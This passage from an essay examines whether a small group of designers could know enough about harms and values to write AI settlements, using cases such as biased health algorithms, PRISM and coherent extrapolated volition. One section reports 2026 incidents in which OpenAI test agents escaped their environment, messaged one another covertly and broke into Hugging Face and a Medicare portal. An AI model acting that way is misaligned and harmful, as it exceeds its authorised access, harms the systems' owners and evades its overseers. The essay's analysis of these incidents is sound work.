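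The company had also not expected the fault to matter so much. It wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. No survey at GPT-4o's launch in 2024 could have fully described a habit that people had yet to form, so this is a modest real example of knowledge that arises through use.

### Users who test the systems they use

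Complaints about GPT-4o were mostly reactions to individual conversations, but users sometimes investigate more deliberately. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named and studied this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. They argued that ordinary users can find harmful behaviour that expert auditors miss, because users encounter a system in real situations and have experience that the auditors lack.

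Twitter used to crop large pictures automatically to make previews. In September 2020 users noticed that the crop seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they began posting tall pictures with one face at each end to see which one the crop kept. Twitter had tested the system for racial bias before releasing it and had found none. The company's researchers tested it again, this time with many pairs of faces, and in 2021 reported that the crop departed from equal treatment by about 4% in favour of white people and about 8% in favour of women. Twitter then largely gave up automatic cropping.

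Users correctly noticed a bias that the company had missed. But they could not have learned its size from the pictures they shared, which suggested a difference much larger than 4%, because people share striking examples far more readily than dull ones. One user looking at one preview could not have found the bias either, since any crop leaves something out. Many people had to try things in public before there was reasonable suspicion of a bias, and measuring it required a systematic comparison.

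To audit a system, users also need to see what it does and be able to try it again. Twitter's users could do both in a few minutes for free. The casual worker with a false debt could at least see her bill. Someone whom an algorithm leaves off a list sees no sign of it and would have no reason to start an audit.

### Harms that no single patient could see

Many American hospitals have used algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. Their main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its extra-care programme.

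Among patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same priority. This happened because the algorithm used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness, and hospitals and insurers had spent about US$1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers calculated that if the programme had given equally ill patients equal priority, the Black share of patients it selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

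A Black woman with five chronic illnesses who just missed the cut-off would not have known she had a score. Even if she had learned that a white man with four illnesses qualified, that would have proved little, because two patients can differ in many other ways. Her doctor would have seen too few patients near the cut-off to notice the pattern. The algorithm's developer could easily have missed it too, since the scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Finding it required someone to pool tens of thousands of records and compare how ill patients were instead of how much their care cost.

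Rare harms follow the same pattern even when nobody has chosen the wrong measure. Suppose that medical AI, following the twelve designers' rule, doubles the frequency of a dangerous reaction from 1 to 2 in 10,000 patients. A doctor with 2,000 patients would expect 0.2 cases without the AI and 0.4 with it, and will most likely see none either way. In a register of 10 million patients, cases would rise from about 1,000 to about 2,000. Chance variation in such counts is only a few dozen, so the register's analysts could hardly miss the increase.

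These cases count against premise 2. Patients know the facts about their own illnesses, but the harm appears only as a pattern across thousands of cases, and no patient could report even a small part of that pattern. Pooled records are still dispersed facts that somebody has put together, as a defender of the premise can point out. But hospitals had already put them together in the ordinary course of business, so a small team with access to the database could find a harm that consulting every patient would have missed.

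The hospital and the algorithm's maker had the relevant records, but outside researchers had to ask the question that revealed the bias. When they contacted the maker, it confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the maker then tried a score that combined illness with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Openness to outsiders helped here, but these outsiders were researchers with access to data, and they knew no more than the hospital about any particular patient. AI systems can now pool some of this kind of information by reading large numbers of conversations, so similar harms may become easier to find from the centre.

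### Harms in the developer's records

Users can't see some harms because the relevant events happen inside the system. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) gives the example of software that keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The user sees the data disappear from the screen. The programmer knows it's still there, but may think of this as a technical trade-off and never connect it with privacy. Managers know who uses the product and how vulnerable those people are, but not how the deletion works. So perhaps nobody in the company sees the problem, even though its employees together know enough to recognize it.

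Two events in 2026 show when people can learn of harm that AI systems do outside the company that developed them. In early July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), saying that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish.

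OpenAI didn't yet realise that the agents were its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison, relays a timeline from an OpenAI presentation. According to that timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was among those affected. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on one of its own systems and began to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials found in the investigation. OpenAI understood that it was looking at the same incident only when Hugging Face answered that it had already cancelled the credentials.

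So the victim knew about the harm at least four days before the developer knew it was the cause. Hugging Face knew that somebody's agents had broken in, and OpenAI had the records that could show whose they were. Each needed the other's information to work out what had happened. This fits premise 2 quite well, except that the knowledge was split between two technology companies and had little to do with the public.

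Knowledge was also spread within OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, the first note that one agent left for others dates from 12 May, and an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI began handling an incident on 5 July, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Some people at OpenAI therefore had an early sign about seven weeks before the company traced the break-in to itself. This case shows that "the developer knew" can be a misleading summary when such signs have not reached the people who decide.

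Outsiders then depended on what OpenAI chose to release. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two companies' accounts on 29 July. By then Hugging Face, the victim, had published 23 pages and OpenAI had published seven bullet points. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own that day, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period did not include the signs from late May.

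In the other event, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Unless the portal's operators had spotted the access themselves, the government could not respond during that time. Ordinary Medicare patients had no way to see that it had happened.

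Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. The victim of a break-in may notice it, as Hugging Face did. But if a model got in, looked around and left, its developer might be the only one to know, and only if someone there read the logs.

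Harms of this sort count against premise 2 when developers write the settlement, as they did with Claude's constitution and much of the White House accord, because developers are a small group that already has the records. A worldwide consultation would add little, since the public cannot see these harms. However, a developer may not look through its own records, or may not tell anyone what it finds. An auditor with a right of access could help with both problems. Even a quite centralised settlement could include such an auditor, provided that the developer does not choose which week the auditor examines.

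### What incident counts leave out

The available counts cannot show what share of AI harms falls into each group. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, relies heavily on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used that database to count 233 incidents for 2024, a record at the time and 56% more than in 2023.

A count of 233 harms is far too low to be believable. OpenAI said in the spring of 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If using it harmed one in a million of them each week, that would be 500 cases a week, or 26,000 a year, from one product. That rate is invented, but even one a hundred times lower would give 260 cases a year. There is no good estimate of how many incidents go unreported, because making one would require an independent way of finding them.

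The catalogue is also likely to miss some harms more than others. A journalist can write about a woman with a false debt, because she knows what happened and can show the letter. A bias in a risk score becomes news only after somebody analyses the data, and an agent's unauthorised access only if the victim detects it or the developer admits it. A database of news stories will therefore make harms look more like the ones premise 2 describes than they are. Rising totals are also hard to interpret, since they may reflect more harm, more AI use or more interested reporters.

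### How far the premise holds for harms

Premise 2 is strongest for local harms that depend on circumstances the affected person knows but the records omit, and the woman with no morphine is a clear case. It's also fairly strong for new side effects while people are still changing how they use a system, though a relative or nurse may notice them instead of the user. It is weak for statistical harms. For events inside an AI system, it can be the reverse of the truth, because the centre may know more than everyone outside it combined.

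One settlement can produce all of these at once. Suppose the medical AI overestimates how long patients from one ethnic group will live by an average of two months. Each family sees only one death, and many patients die sooner than predicted even when the estimates are sound. A national register could reveal the error within a year. Suppose the AI also sometimes passes a patient's question to another company's system, though nobody intended it to. Only the developer's logs would show that. The twelve designers would be right to order the register and demand the logs, and they could do both without consulting a single patient.

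Neither step would tell them about the morphine. They might think to add a question about local drug supplies to the register, but probably only after somebody in the district had raised the matter. Even then, the report would have to affect their decisions. In Robodebt, the people affected had supplied the correct figures years before the first false bill went out, but the scheme's designers chose to rely on a different source.

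## Whether people's values are knowledge that only they hold

Values look like the best case for premise 2 of the knowledge argument, because each person seems to be the authority on their own values. The twelve designers of the medical rule could not learn from a national register or the developer's logs how much a man minds hearing the number before his daughter's wedding.

The American philosopher John Dewey defended democracy partly on this ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy*, he was answering sceptics about popular participation such as Walter Lippmann. Dewey (1927) wrote in *The public and its problems* that the man who wears a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", though the shoemaker may know best how to mend it. He thought experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to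 serve. He valued voting largely because people have to consult and argue first, which brings their troubles to light.

Someone whose shoe pinches already feels it and can easily say so. People's values about AI may be similar, in that people could state them if asked. But their values may also be tacit and show only in particular choices. Or people may form their values as they live, argue and choose, in which case they have nothing to report yet. How much a small group could learn about people's values depends on which of these is true.

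### Opinions that people can state

If values are opinions that people can state, they are dispersed but fairly easy to collect. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 about how AI language models should behave. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that various qualities were important. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness got average scores between 86 and 89, with little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values got an average score of 54, with answers spread widely in both directions.

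The researchers paid £9 an hour for a task that included some conversations with AI models and took 70 minutes on average. Participants' pay came to about £16,000 in total, which even a very small group of designers could afford. The sample was too white, Western and educated to represent the world, and everyone spoke English, but more money can largely fix that. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who answered in their own languages.

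However, people's general opinions are little help in deciding particular cases. When PRISM's participants described their values in their own words, they often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. Two patients might both list honesty and empathy, though one wants to know how long she has to live and the other wants his children to break the news. The twelve would learn from these answers that both patients care about the same things, but not what the AI should tell either of them.

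### Values that show only in choices

People may reveal more when they react to a particular answer. In the second part of PRISM, each participant was asked to hold six conversations with AI models, two on any topic, two touching on their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect". The participant then continued the conversation with their favourite model, and afterwards rated how well that model had done and what had mattered in choosing it.

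These later ratings agreed closely with each other, but correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey. We would expect this if people's values were partly tacit, but also if all four answers were fluent, since someone who cares a lot about fluency would then choose on other grounds. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the gap.

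The disagreement among people in PRISM is of more lasting interest than which models they liked, since the models date from 2023. Some of that disagreement remained when people asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants opened with some version of "Does God exist?", and people in groups like this one still preferred different answers.

If people's choices show their values, designers can learn those values by watching people choose, just as engineers taught cars to drive from examples. But designers can learn only about the options people are offered. Zhang and colleagues imagine a person who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, people's choices cannot reveal that some of them wanted a religious one.

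The Meta study tested how serious this problem is. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared replies that expressed different values, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from religious and traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security ("survival" values) to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Each participant saw 20 of the requests and picked a favourite reply to each. In all five countries the typical person came out near the middle of both scales, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations.

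The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 AI models and had another model score the replies. In English, all of the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of the participants. The scoring model agreed with human labels between 80% and 91% of the time. The models being tested also had no information about who was asking, and a chatbot that had talked with a religious user for a year might well answer her differently.

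Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four replies generated in the usual way included a traditional one. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for four replies that "represent diverse values". Models trained on the usual kind of data barely moved towards the values the researchers were trying to teach, even when the replies came from 21 different models. Those trained on choices among the more varied replies beat their original versions in around 70% to 90% of comparisons.

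Here a central group corrected its own oversight with few resources. Meta then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, and published them as the Community Alignment dataset. So a small group can learn a good deal about tacit values. But the researchers could tell that traditional replies were missing because decades of surveys had already identified tradition as something people differ about. If people also differ in a way that nobody has thought to measure, the designers may not know that it is missing from the replies they offer.

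### Values that people form as they go

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a large one. In an invented example, the first is a 90% chance of $10 and the second a 30% chance of $30, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people chose the safer gamble but, when asked to price each one, often gave the riskier gamble the higher price. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

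A person who had a fixed ranking would give the same order both times. Slovic and Lichtenstein came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the form of the question affects the result. Naming a price, for instance, draws attention to the size of the prize. The twelve designers could run into the same difficulty. "Would you want to know?" and "How upset would you be if the AI kept this from you?" might produce different rankings of patients' wishes, and there may be no neutral wording to show which is the true one.

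People do have some settled values. A woman who has prayed every day for sixty years won't lose her faith because someone rewords a survey question. The gambles were unfamiliar, about equally good, and unimportant to the people judging them. The finding therefore applies best to new and closely balanced choices, which for now include many questions about AI.

People form other values over weeks or years, often in conversation. Dewey thought that people have only a confused idea of their common interests until they have to discuss them. A patient may discover what she wants by talking to her sister and changing her mind twice. Until then, the twelve can predict what she will want, but they cannot collect that knowledge from her. Strictly speaking, premise 2 is false in this case, since nobody holds the knowledge yet. The knowledge argument still applies in a different form, because a settlement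 would need to give people room to work out what they value, and would then need to respond to what they decide.

A settlement will help to form people's values, so their later approval of it is weak evidence that it was a good one. For example, children who grow up asking an AI about death may come to prefer its frankness to their parents' tact. The designers could then point to high approval of the rule that made the AI frank, but the rule would have helped to produce that approval.

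### Mistakes about one's own good

People can also be wrong about what is good for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted AI models to seem human, despite evidence that this can do harm. Similarly, someone whose shoes feel comfortable may not know that they are ruining her knees. Dewey's division of labour can handle this kind of mistake, because he wanted experts to find out the facts and the public to judge what those facts meant for its concerns. In this example, a doctor would tell the wearer about her knees, and she would decide whether she still wants the shoes.

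People who have adapted to deprivation are a harder case. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences "adaptive" when they shrink to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Martha Nussbaum, also a philosopher, wrote about malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not see this as unjust until they learned from a government programme that things could be different. In the district without morphine, patients might likewise say in a survey that they are content with their care, because they have never seen anyone die without pain.

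So an outsider who knows what morphine does knows something about what is good for these patients that they don't know themselves. Nussbaum concluded that everybody is entitled to certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not they ask for them. A small group could write a list like that and get much of it right.

But the diagnosis of adaptation is convincing largely because the women in her example changed their minds once they saw an alternative. Without such a test, designers could dismiss any wish they disliked as adaptive. A woman who wants her children to carry the news may have learned never to expect a say in anything, or she may trust her children. To find out, somebody would have to offer her a real alternative and see whether she takes it. Adaptation is a good reason to distrust a quick survey, but better evidence would still have to come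 from her.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI should actively help people to flourish, and tries to avoid paternalism. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Consented guidance suits people who know their own weaknesses, such as a man who asks the AI not to tell him the number before the wedding, even if he begs. It helps people less if they have adapted to their circumstances, because they see no problem and have no reason to ask for guidance.

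### Moral truth, false beliefs and malice

Some philosophers hold that some moral truths do not depend on what anybody wants. On this view, if it is wrong to deceive a dying person, it is wrong even in a town where everyone prefers deception. An expert in ethics, or anyone who reflected carefully, might discover this without surveying the town.

It seems that a few general terms of a settlement can be decided without polling anyone, such as that medical AI should not torture patients. Most moral theories, however, give some weight to how people fare and what they have agreed to. Someone who had found the true theory still could not work out from it whether a particular patient would find frankness cruel.

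The twelve would also have to recognise the truth when they saw it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* asks how the Ancient Greeks could have instructed a powerful AI without forcing later generations to live by Greek morals. Even if they realised they might be mistaken, telling the AI to do what is right would not have solved the problem. They would have needed to turn "right" into a question definite enough for a machine to compute, and their moral mistakes could have affected how they defined it.

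Values can also rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man refuses morphine because he wants to live until a wedding and thinks the drug would kill him within the hour. If the designers record his refusal as a value, they misunderstand what he wants. A good decision needs both their knowledge of pharmacology and his knowledge of the wedding.

Other values are malicious. Somebody may want the AI to withhold pain relief from people of another religion. Under Premise 1, designers need to know people's values, but they don't have to satisfy them all. Knowing that a malicious wish exists helps them predict how people will misuse the system. The designers still have to decide which wishes to disregard, and if nobody can challenge them, they will decide by their own values.

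### When values conflict

Even if the twelve learned exactly what everyone valued, they would have to choose between people who disagree. In PRISM, a mild example, Kirk and colleagues looked for the single model that would best suit their representative American sample. People shown the most popular model alongside three others picked at random would choose it only 45% of the time. The figure could only be lower if they saw all 20 others at once.

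The researchers also simulated letting small panels choose one model for everybody. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited the rest of the population. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a poor one. This is some evidence against letting twelve people go by their own tastes, although the designers of the medical rule are at least trying to serve others. The result supports choosing a larger and more representative panel, but a hundred people is still a tiny group, so it doesn't show that millions of people have to take part.

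More troublingly, panels made up entirely of white Americans chose models that appeared to suit the population better on average than those chosen by mixed panels, but were a worse fit for people who were not white. More data could make both figures more precise, but it could not settle whether the better average justified the worse fit for the minority. Theorems about voting also show that no formula for combining preferences can meet every reasonable demand.

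Letting each patient choose a frank AI or a reticent one would avoid some of these conflicts. Individual choice won't work for a question such as who may build a dangerous AI system, because everybody has to live with the same answer. Somebody has to decide, and we can't infer who that should be from the fact that values are dispersed.

### An AI that works out what people would want

Designers who take these problems seriously might try to avoid specifying the values at all. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known proposal of this kind. It describes a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would give him what he asked for but not the diamond he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose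 if he knew the facts.

In the proposal, an extremely capable AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed. It would then estimate what they would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would act on these wishes where they largely agreed across humanity.

Yudkowsky names three things that could make an extrapolation unreliable. "Spread" means the AI cannot predict which way a person would go. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's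 wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop instead of guessing.

He changed his mind about some of these rules before finishing the essay, and came to see the whole scheme as a starting procedure that could replace itself with whatever humanity would prefer. Yudkowsky's later description, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the scheme only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals.

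The proposal answers most of the objections to relying on what people say they value. Fred's false belief about the boxes would not affect the result, because the AI would work out what he would want if he knew more. Someone who has adapted to deprivation might want more after seeing the alternatives. If Fred wants to murder a man he hates, but also wishes he were not the kind of person who kills from hatred, the AI would disregard his desire to murder. If a moral argument would convince anyone who listened with an open mind, it would convince the extrapolated people too.

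If an AI could model minds this well, its designers would no longer need to find out what patients want, but they would still have to decide whose wishes it should extrapolate, how to extrapolate them, and how to combine the results. Yudkowsky would start from the people alive at the time and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, who would have no say in that decision. He also worries that a six-month-old, extrapolated alone, might never turn into anything like an adult, because the idea that babies should grow up comes from their parents. That is one reason he prefers a collective procedure to one that treats each person separately.

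It is just as hard to say what would make a person wiser. One woman might expect to become wiser by reading philosophy and another by going to church, and each might end up with the values her method encourages. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures could lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind much, as long as the result is a good place to live.

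He also accepts that an extrapolated majority of 80% might vote to take away the influence of the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this with a list of rights because he thinks that would amount to programmers taking over the world, and he expects that he would get at least three in ten of the rights wrong. He considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and switch the system off, but not change the outcome. He acknowledges that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he would let the programmers try up to three procedures in total if the first fails.

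The proposal therefore moves the knowledge problem from people's wishes to the method of extrapolating them. The problem is smaller in one way, since the designers need a sound method rather than knowledge of what eight billion people want. But people disagree about the method as well, and a mistake in it could affect every outcome. Those who dislike an outcome would have no obvious way to appeal. Yudkowsky suggests that the system might reasonably not answer their objections at all, though he expects direct voting to take over as people become wiser. Until then, the results would come from a method that a small group had designed centrally, even if that group had not chosen the results themselves.

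The proposal is also least useful where people haven't yet formed their values. If a patient's wishes will depend on which of her sisters visits first, the AI cannot say what she would want. Yudkowsky's rule in such cases is to leave the options open until people decide. That is sensible, but it means that the AI, like everyone else, has to wait for people to make up their minds.

### Leaving no fingerprints on the future

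Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related argument that doesn't rely on a particular method of extrapolation. He thinks a small group may have to take drastic action to stop somebody from destroying the world with AI, though he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration if he expected one. In his view, the group must avoid imposing its own values on the future. It should remove the immediate danger and leave the larger questions to a process that allows for moral growth. He thinks it would be a tragedy to fix a modern society's morals permanently, as it would have been to fix the Romans'.

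The group needs to know much less for this than it would to write a full settlement. It doesn't need to know what people value about death, work or religion to stop an AI that would kill everyone. Soares also expects much of the difficulty to go away if humanity takes its time after the emergency, in what some philosophers call a long reflection.

Yet removing the danger would itself settle one important matter, who may build advanced AI. To enforce that decision, the group might have to shut down data centres or inspect laboratories all over the world, which could cause side effects and local harms it did not foresee. For example, a hospital might lose the system that reads its scans.

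Choosing a process that allows for moral growth isn't neutral either. Someone who believes that scripture has already settled moral questions may see it as a plan for slowly abandoning the truth. Soares could reply that such a person would still be free to argue their case, and would lose that freedom if a rival group fixed its own values forever. That seems a good reason to prefer his approach to a permanent code. But it is an argument about which values the process should respect, and the small group would have to accept it for everyone before the process began.

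Some questions must be answered before humanity finishes reflecting. Patients, for example, will keep asking medical AI how long they have to live, and somebody will have to decide what it tells them.

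## Collecting the knowledge without a price system

Hayek could offer market prices as an alternative to central planning, but critics of centrally designed AI settlements have no such mechanism to recommend. So even if no small group can gather enough of the dispersed knowledge (premise 3), a more inclusive process might not use more of it (premise 4).

### Harms that raise no price

Suppose the medical rule leads patients to stop mentioning their pain. Nobody buys or sells that effect, so the twelve designers can't learn of it from a rising price. The same is true of moral concerns. A woman who thinks it cruel for a machine to tell strangers they are dying can't show this by what she buys, because she isn't the one using the AI.

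Governments can create some of the missing prices. If a state caps pollution and lets factories trade permits, polluting costs money, and trading reveals which factories can cut back most cheaply. But officials have to know about the pollution and decide how much to allow before anyone can trade. The designers of an AI settlement need the most help with that earlier step.

Gogoll, who described the software that keeps deleted data, also finds no substitute for prices inside companies. He thinks budgets and performance targets at least expose waste over time, but nothing similar exposes an unethical design decision until it has harmed people outside the company. He traces this to three causes, which he illustrates with an invented insurance company.

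The company's software turns each customer's address into statistics about the neighbourhood and uses them in a risk score. The data engineer knows that these statistics track race and income. The actuaries know that the score helps set the price of health and life insurance, and the lawyers know that many places forbid pricing by race. The marketing team knows that the company advertises its AI as fair. Somebody has to put these facts together to see that the company may be charging people more because of the racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

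The engineer might have enough facts and still not recognise the problem, because in her work neighbourhood statistics are just a way to improve predictions. If she does raise it, colleagues may discount her concern because ethics isn't her job. They might ask her to run a statistical test, or pass the matter to lawyers who don't understand the software and advise caution.

The facts are scattered, people fail to recognise what matters, and testimony is discounted. Gogoll argues that no single remedy can deal with all three causes. Ethics training won't help if managers ignore the warnings it produces, and a reporting channel is of little use to people who don't realise what they should report. Admirers of Hayek would let the people on the spot decide, but giving an engineer more authority wouldn't change the decision if the engineer sees only a useful statistic.

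Gogoll illustrates this with invented numbers. Of ten ethically important aspects of a decision, somebody in the company is in a position to see six, people recognise three, and only one affects the decision, so 90% are lost. In this example, removing one cause while the others remain would seem to help, although Gogoll claims that it brings no net improvement. If managers acted on everything that people recognised, three aspects would count instead of one, though 70% would still be lost. If people recognised all six that they could see, and managers still acted on a third of them, two would count.

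His paper is conceptual and concerns software organisations, so it doesn't measure these losses in a real company, let alone in a whole society. But the same pattern appeared with GPT-4o, when testers felt that something was off and OpenAI went by its numbers. The pattern also suggests a weakness in premise 4, since inviting more people mainly solves the problem of scattered facts. A pharmacist who joins the twelve designers may not think to mention the morphine, and the doctors in the room may not treat a nurse's impressions as evidence.

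### Thirty clauses and a billion packages

People can also report only so much, however perceptive they are. A settlement with thirty clauses, each of which can be in or out, has 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible packages. How much a designer has to learn about one person's values depends on whether the clauses affect one another.

If the clauses don't affect each other's value to her, she has to supply only thirty numbers, one for how much better or worse each clause would make things for her. The value of any package is then the sum of the numbers for its clauses. But one clause might let the AI give a prognosis at home, and another might let families share an account. She might welcome either clause alone but hate the two together, because her son would read the prognosis first. If clauses interact only in pairs, she has to supply 30 numbers for the clauses and 435 for the pairs, which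 a patient interviewer might be able to collect. If every combination can matter in its own way, she has to value each package separately, which would take 34 years at one package a second without stopping.

An auctioneer can sell a painting to the person who values it most without learning how much more she would have paid, but there is no such shortcut in general for finding the best package. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved this in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* by studying auctions in which bidders want combinations of items. With two bidders and thirty items, any procedure that always finds the most valuable division must convey at least as much information as a full list of one bidder's values, which is more than a billion numbers.

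Their main result is about auctions, but the reasoning behind it assumes only a set of possible outcomes and people who put a money value on them, so it should also cover two people who have to live under the same package. Suppose a brother and sister have opposite tastes, so that their values for every package add up to 100. All the packages are then equally good in total. If the sister's value for one package rises by one point, that package becomes the best, and a procedure that never checked it could miss it. Since it might be any of the billion packages, a procedure that guarantees the best one has to check them all.

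This limit applies to every method of communication, including markets and votes, even if everybody is honest. Nisan and Segal also show that any procedure that finds the best outcome must reveal supporting prices, at which each person would choose that outcome for themselves. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extended the approach to a large class of rules for collective choice. In a survey chapter, Segal describes the result as a formal version of Hayek's insight about prices.

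In a textbook market, one price per kilo of tin is enough. If the clauses of a settlement interact freely, nearly every package of clauses would need its own price, and those prices might have to differ from person to person. So even if people could trade clauses, there might be far too many prices for anyone to use.

Even settling for a good outcome instead of the best one can require an unmanageable amount of communication. For an auction of forty items between two bidders, Nisan and Segal calculate that guaranteeing any improvement on selling everything as one lot could take 164 years of continuous typing. That figure is for the worst case, and real people's values are probably much more orderly. If a bidder values any bundle at the sum of its items' separate values, the bidder needs to report only one number per item. Nisan and Segal want anyone who proposes an auction design to say which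 kinds of preferences it works well for.

This limit does not favor inclusive processes, because a whole society cannot compare a billion packages any better than twelve people can. But it is a reason for drafters to keep clauses separate. If they can arrange thirty clauses in ten groups of three, with interactions only inside each group, a person has to supply 70 numbers instead of a billion. The twelve could collect those numbers from a good sample of patients, so premise 3 is fairly weak for this kind of settlement, at least for values that people can state.

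### False votes and circular majorities

People may also have reasons to lie. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe must choose one rule for a hospital's AI. When a patient asks how long they have to live, the AI can answer frankly, refer them to a doctor, or tell the family first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Frank answer | Doctor | Family |
| Ben | Doctor | Family | Frank answer |
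| Chloe | Family | Frank answer | Doctor |

Each of them hands in a ranking. The hospital first compares frank answers with referral to a doctor, then compares the winner with telling the family. If everyone is honest, frank answers win the first comparison by two to one and lose the second by the same margin, so the AI tells the family, which is Anna's last choice. If she claims to like referral best, it wins both comparisons with her support and Ben's. She gets her second choice by lying, and the hospital wrongly believes that most of them prefer referral to frank answers.

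A different voting rule would not remove the problem. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that pick one winner without using chance and let voters rank the options however they like. If at least three options can win and no single voter always gets their way, in some situation a voter will do better by giving a false ranking.

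The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where nobody gains by voting against the one they prefer. Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Nisan and Segal describe a scheme that pays each person the value that everyone else reports getting from the outcome, so everyone wants the total, including their own value, to be as high as possible. Fees can recover the cost. But the scheme measures wishes in money, which puts a poor patient at a disadvantage.

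People also have less reason to lie when they don't know how others will vote. Anna's lie worked because she knew how the other two would vote, and a voter among millions rarely has such useful information. The temptation to lie isn't a reason to prefer central design, since some people would also exaggerate in a survey run by the twelve if they could guess how the twelve would use the answers.

The three people's rankings would conflict even if everyone reported them honestly. Two of the three prefer a frank answer over a doctor, two prefer a doctor over telling the family, and two prefer telling the family over a frank answer. Whatever the hospital chooses, a majority would rather have one of the other options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest demands at once. The rule should always produce a consistent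 collective ranking, put one option above another if everybody does, compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and the hospital could do more if it also knew how much each option mattered to each person. But it would have to find that out, and people can exaggerate. Nisan and Segal point out that the theorem didn't make real institutions useless, because it led researchers to study which ones work under which conditions. It does rule out the hope that an inclusive enough process would always uncover a single thing that the people want.

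### How a minority's need can drop out of AI training

Developers of AI models combine people's preferences whenever they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give every answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of two answers, the usual method assumes that people choose the first with probability

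e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores mean even odds, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. This is a reasonable description of one person who sometimes makes mistakes. It describes a crowd badly, because people in a crowd want different things and the scoring model doesn't know who is choosing.

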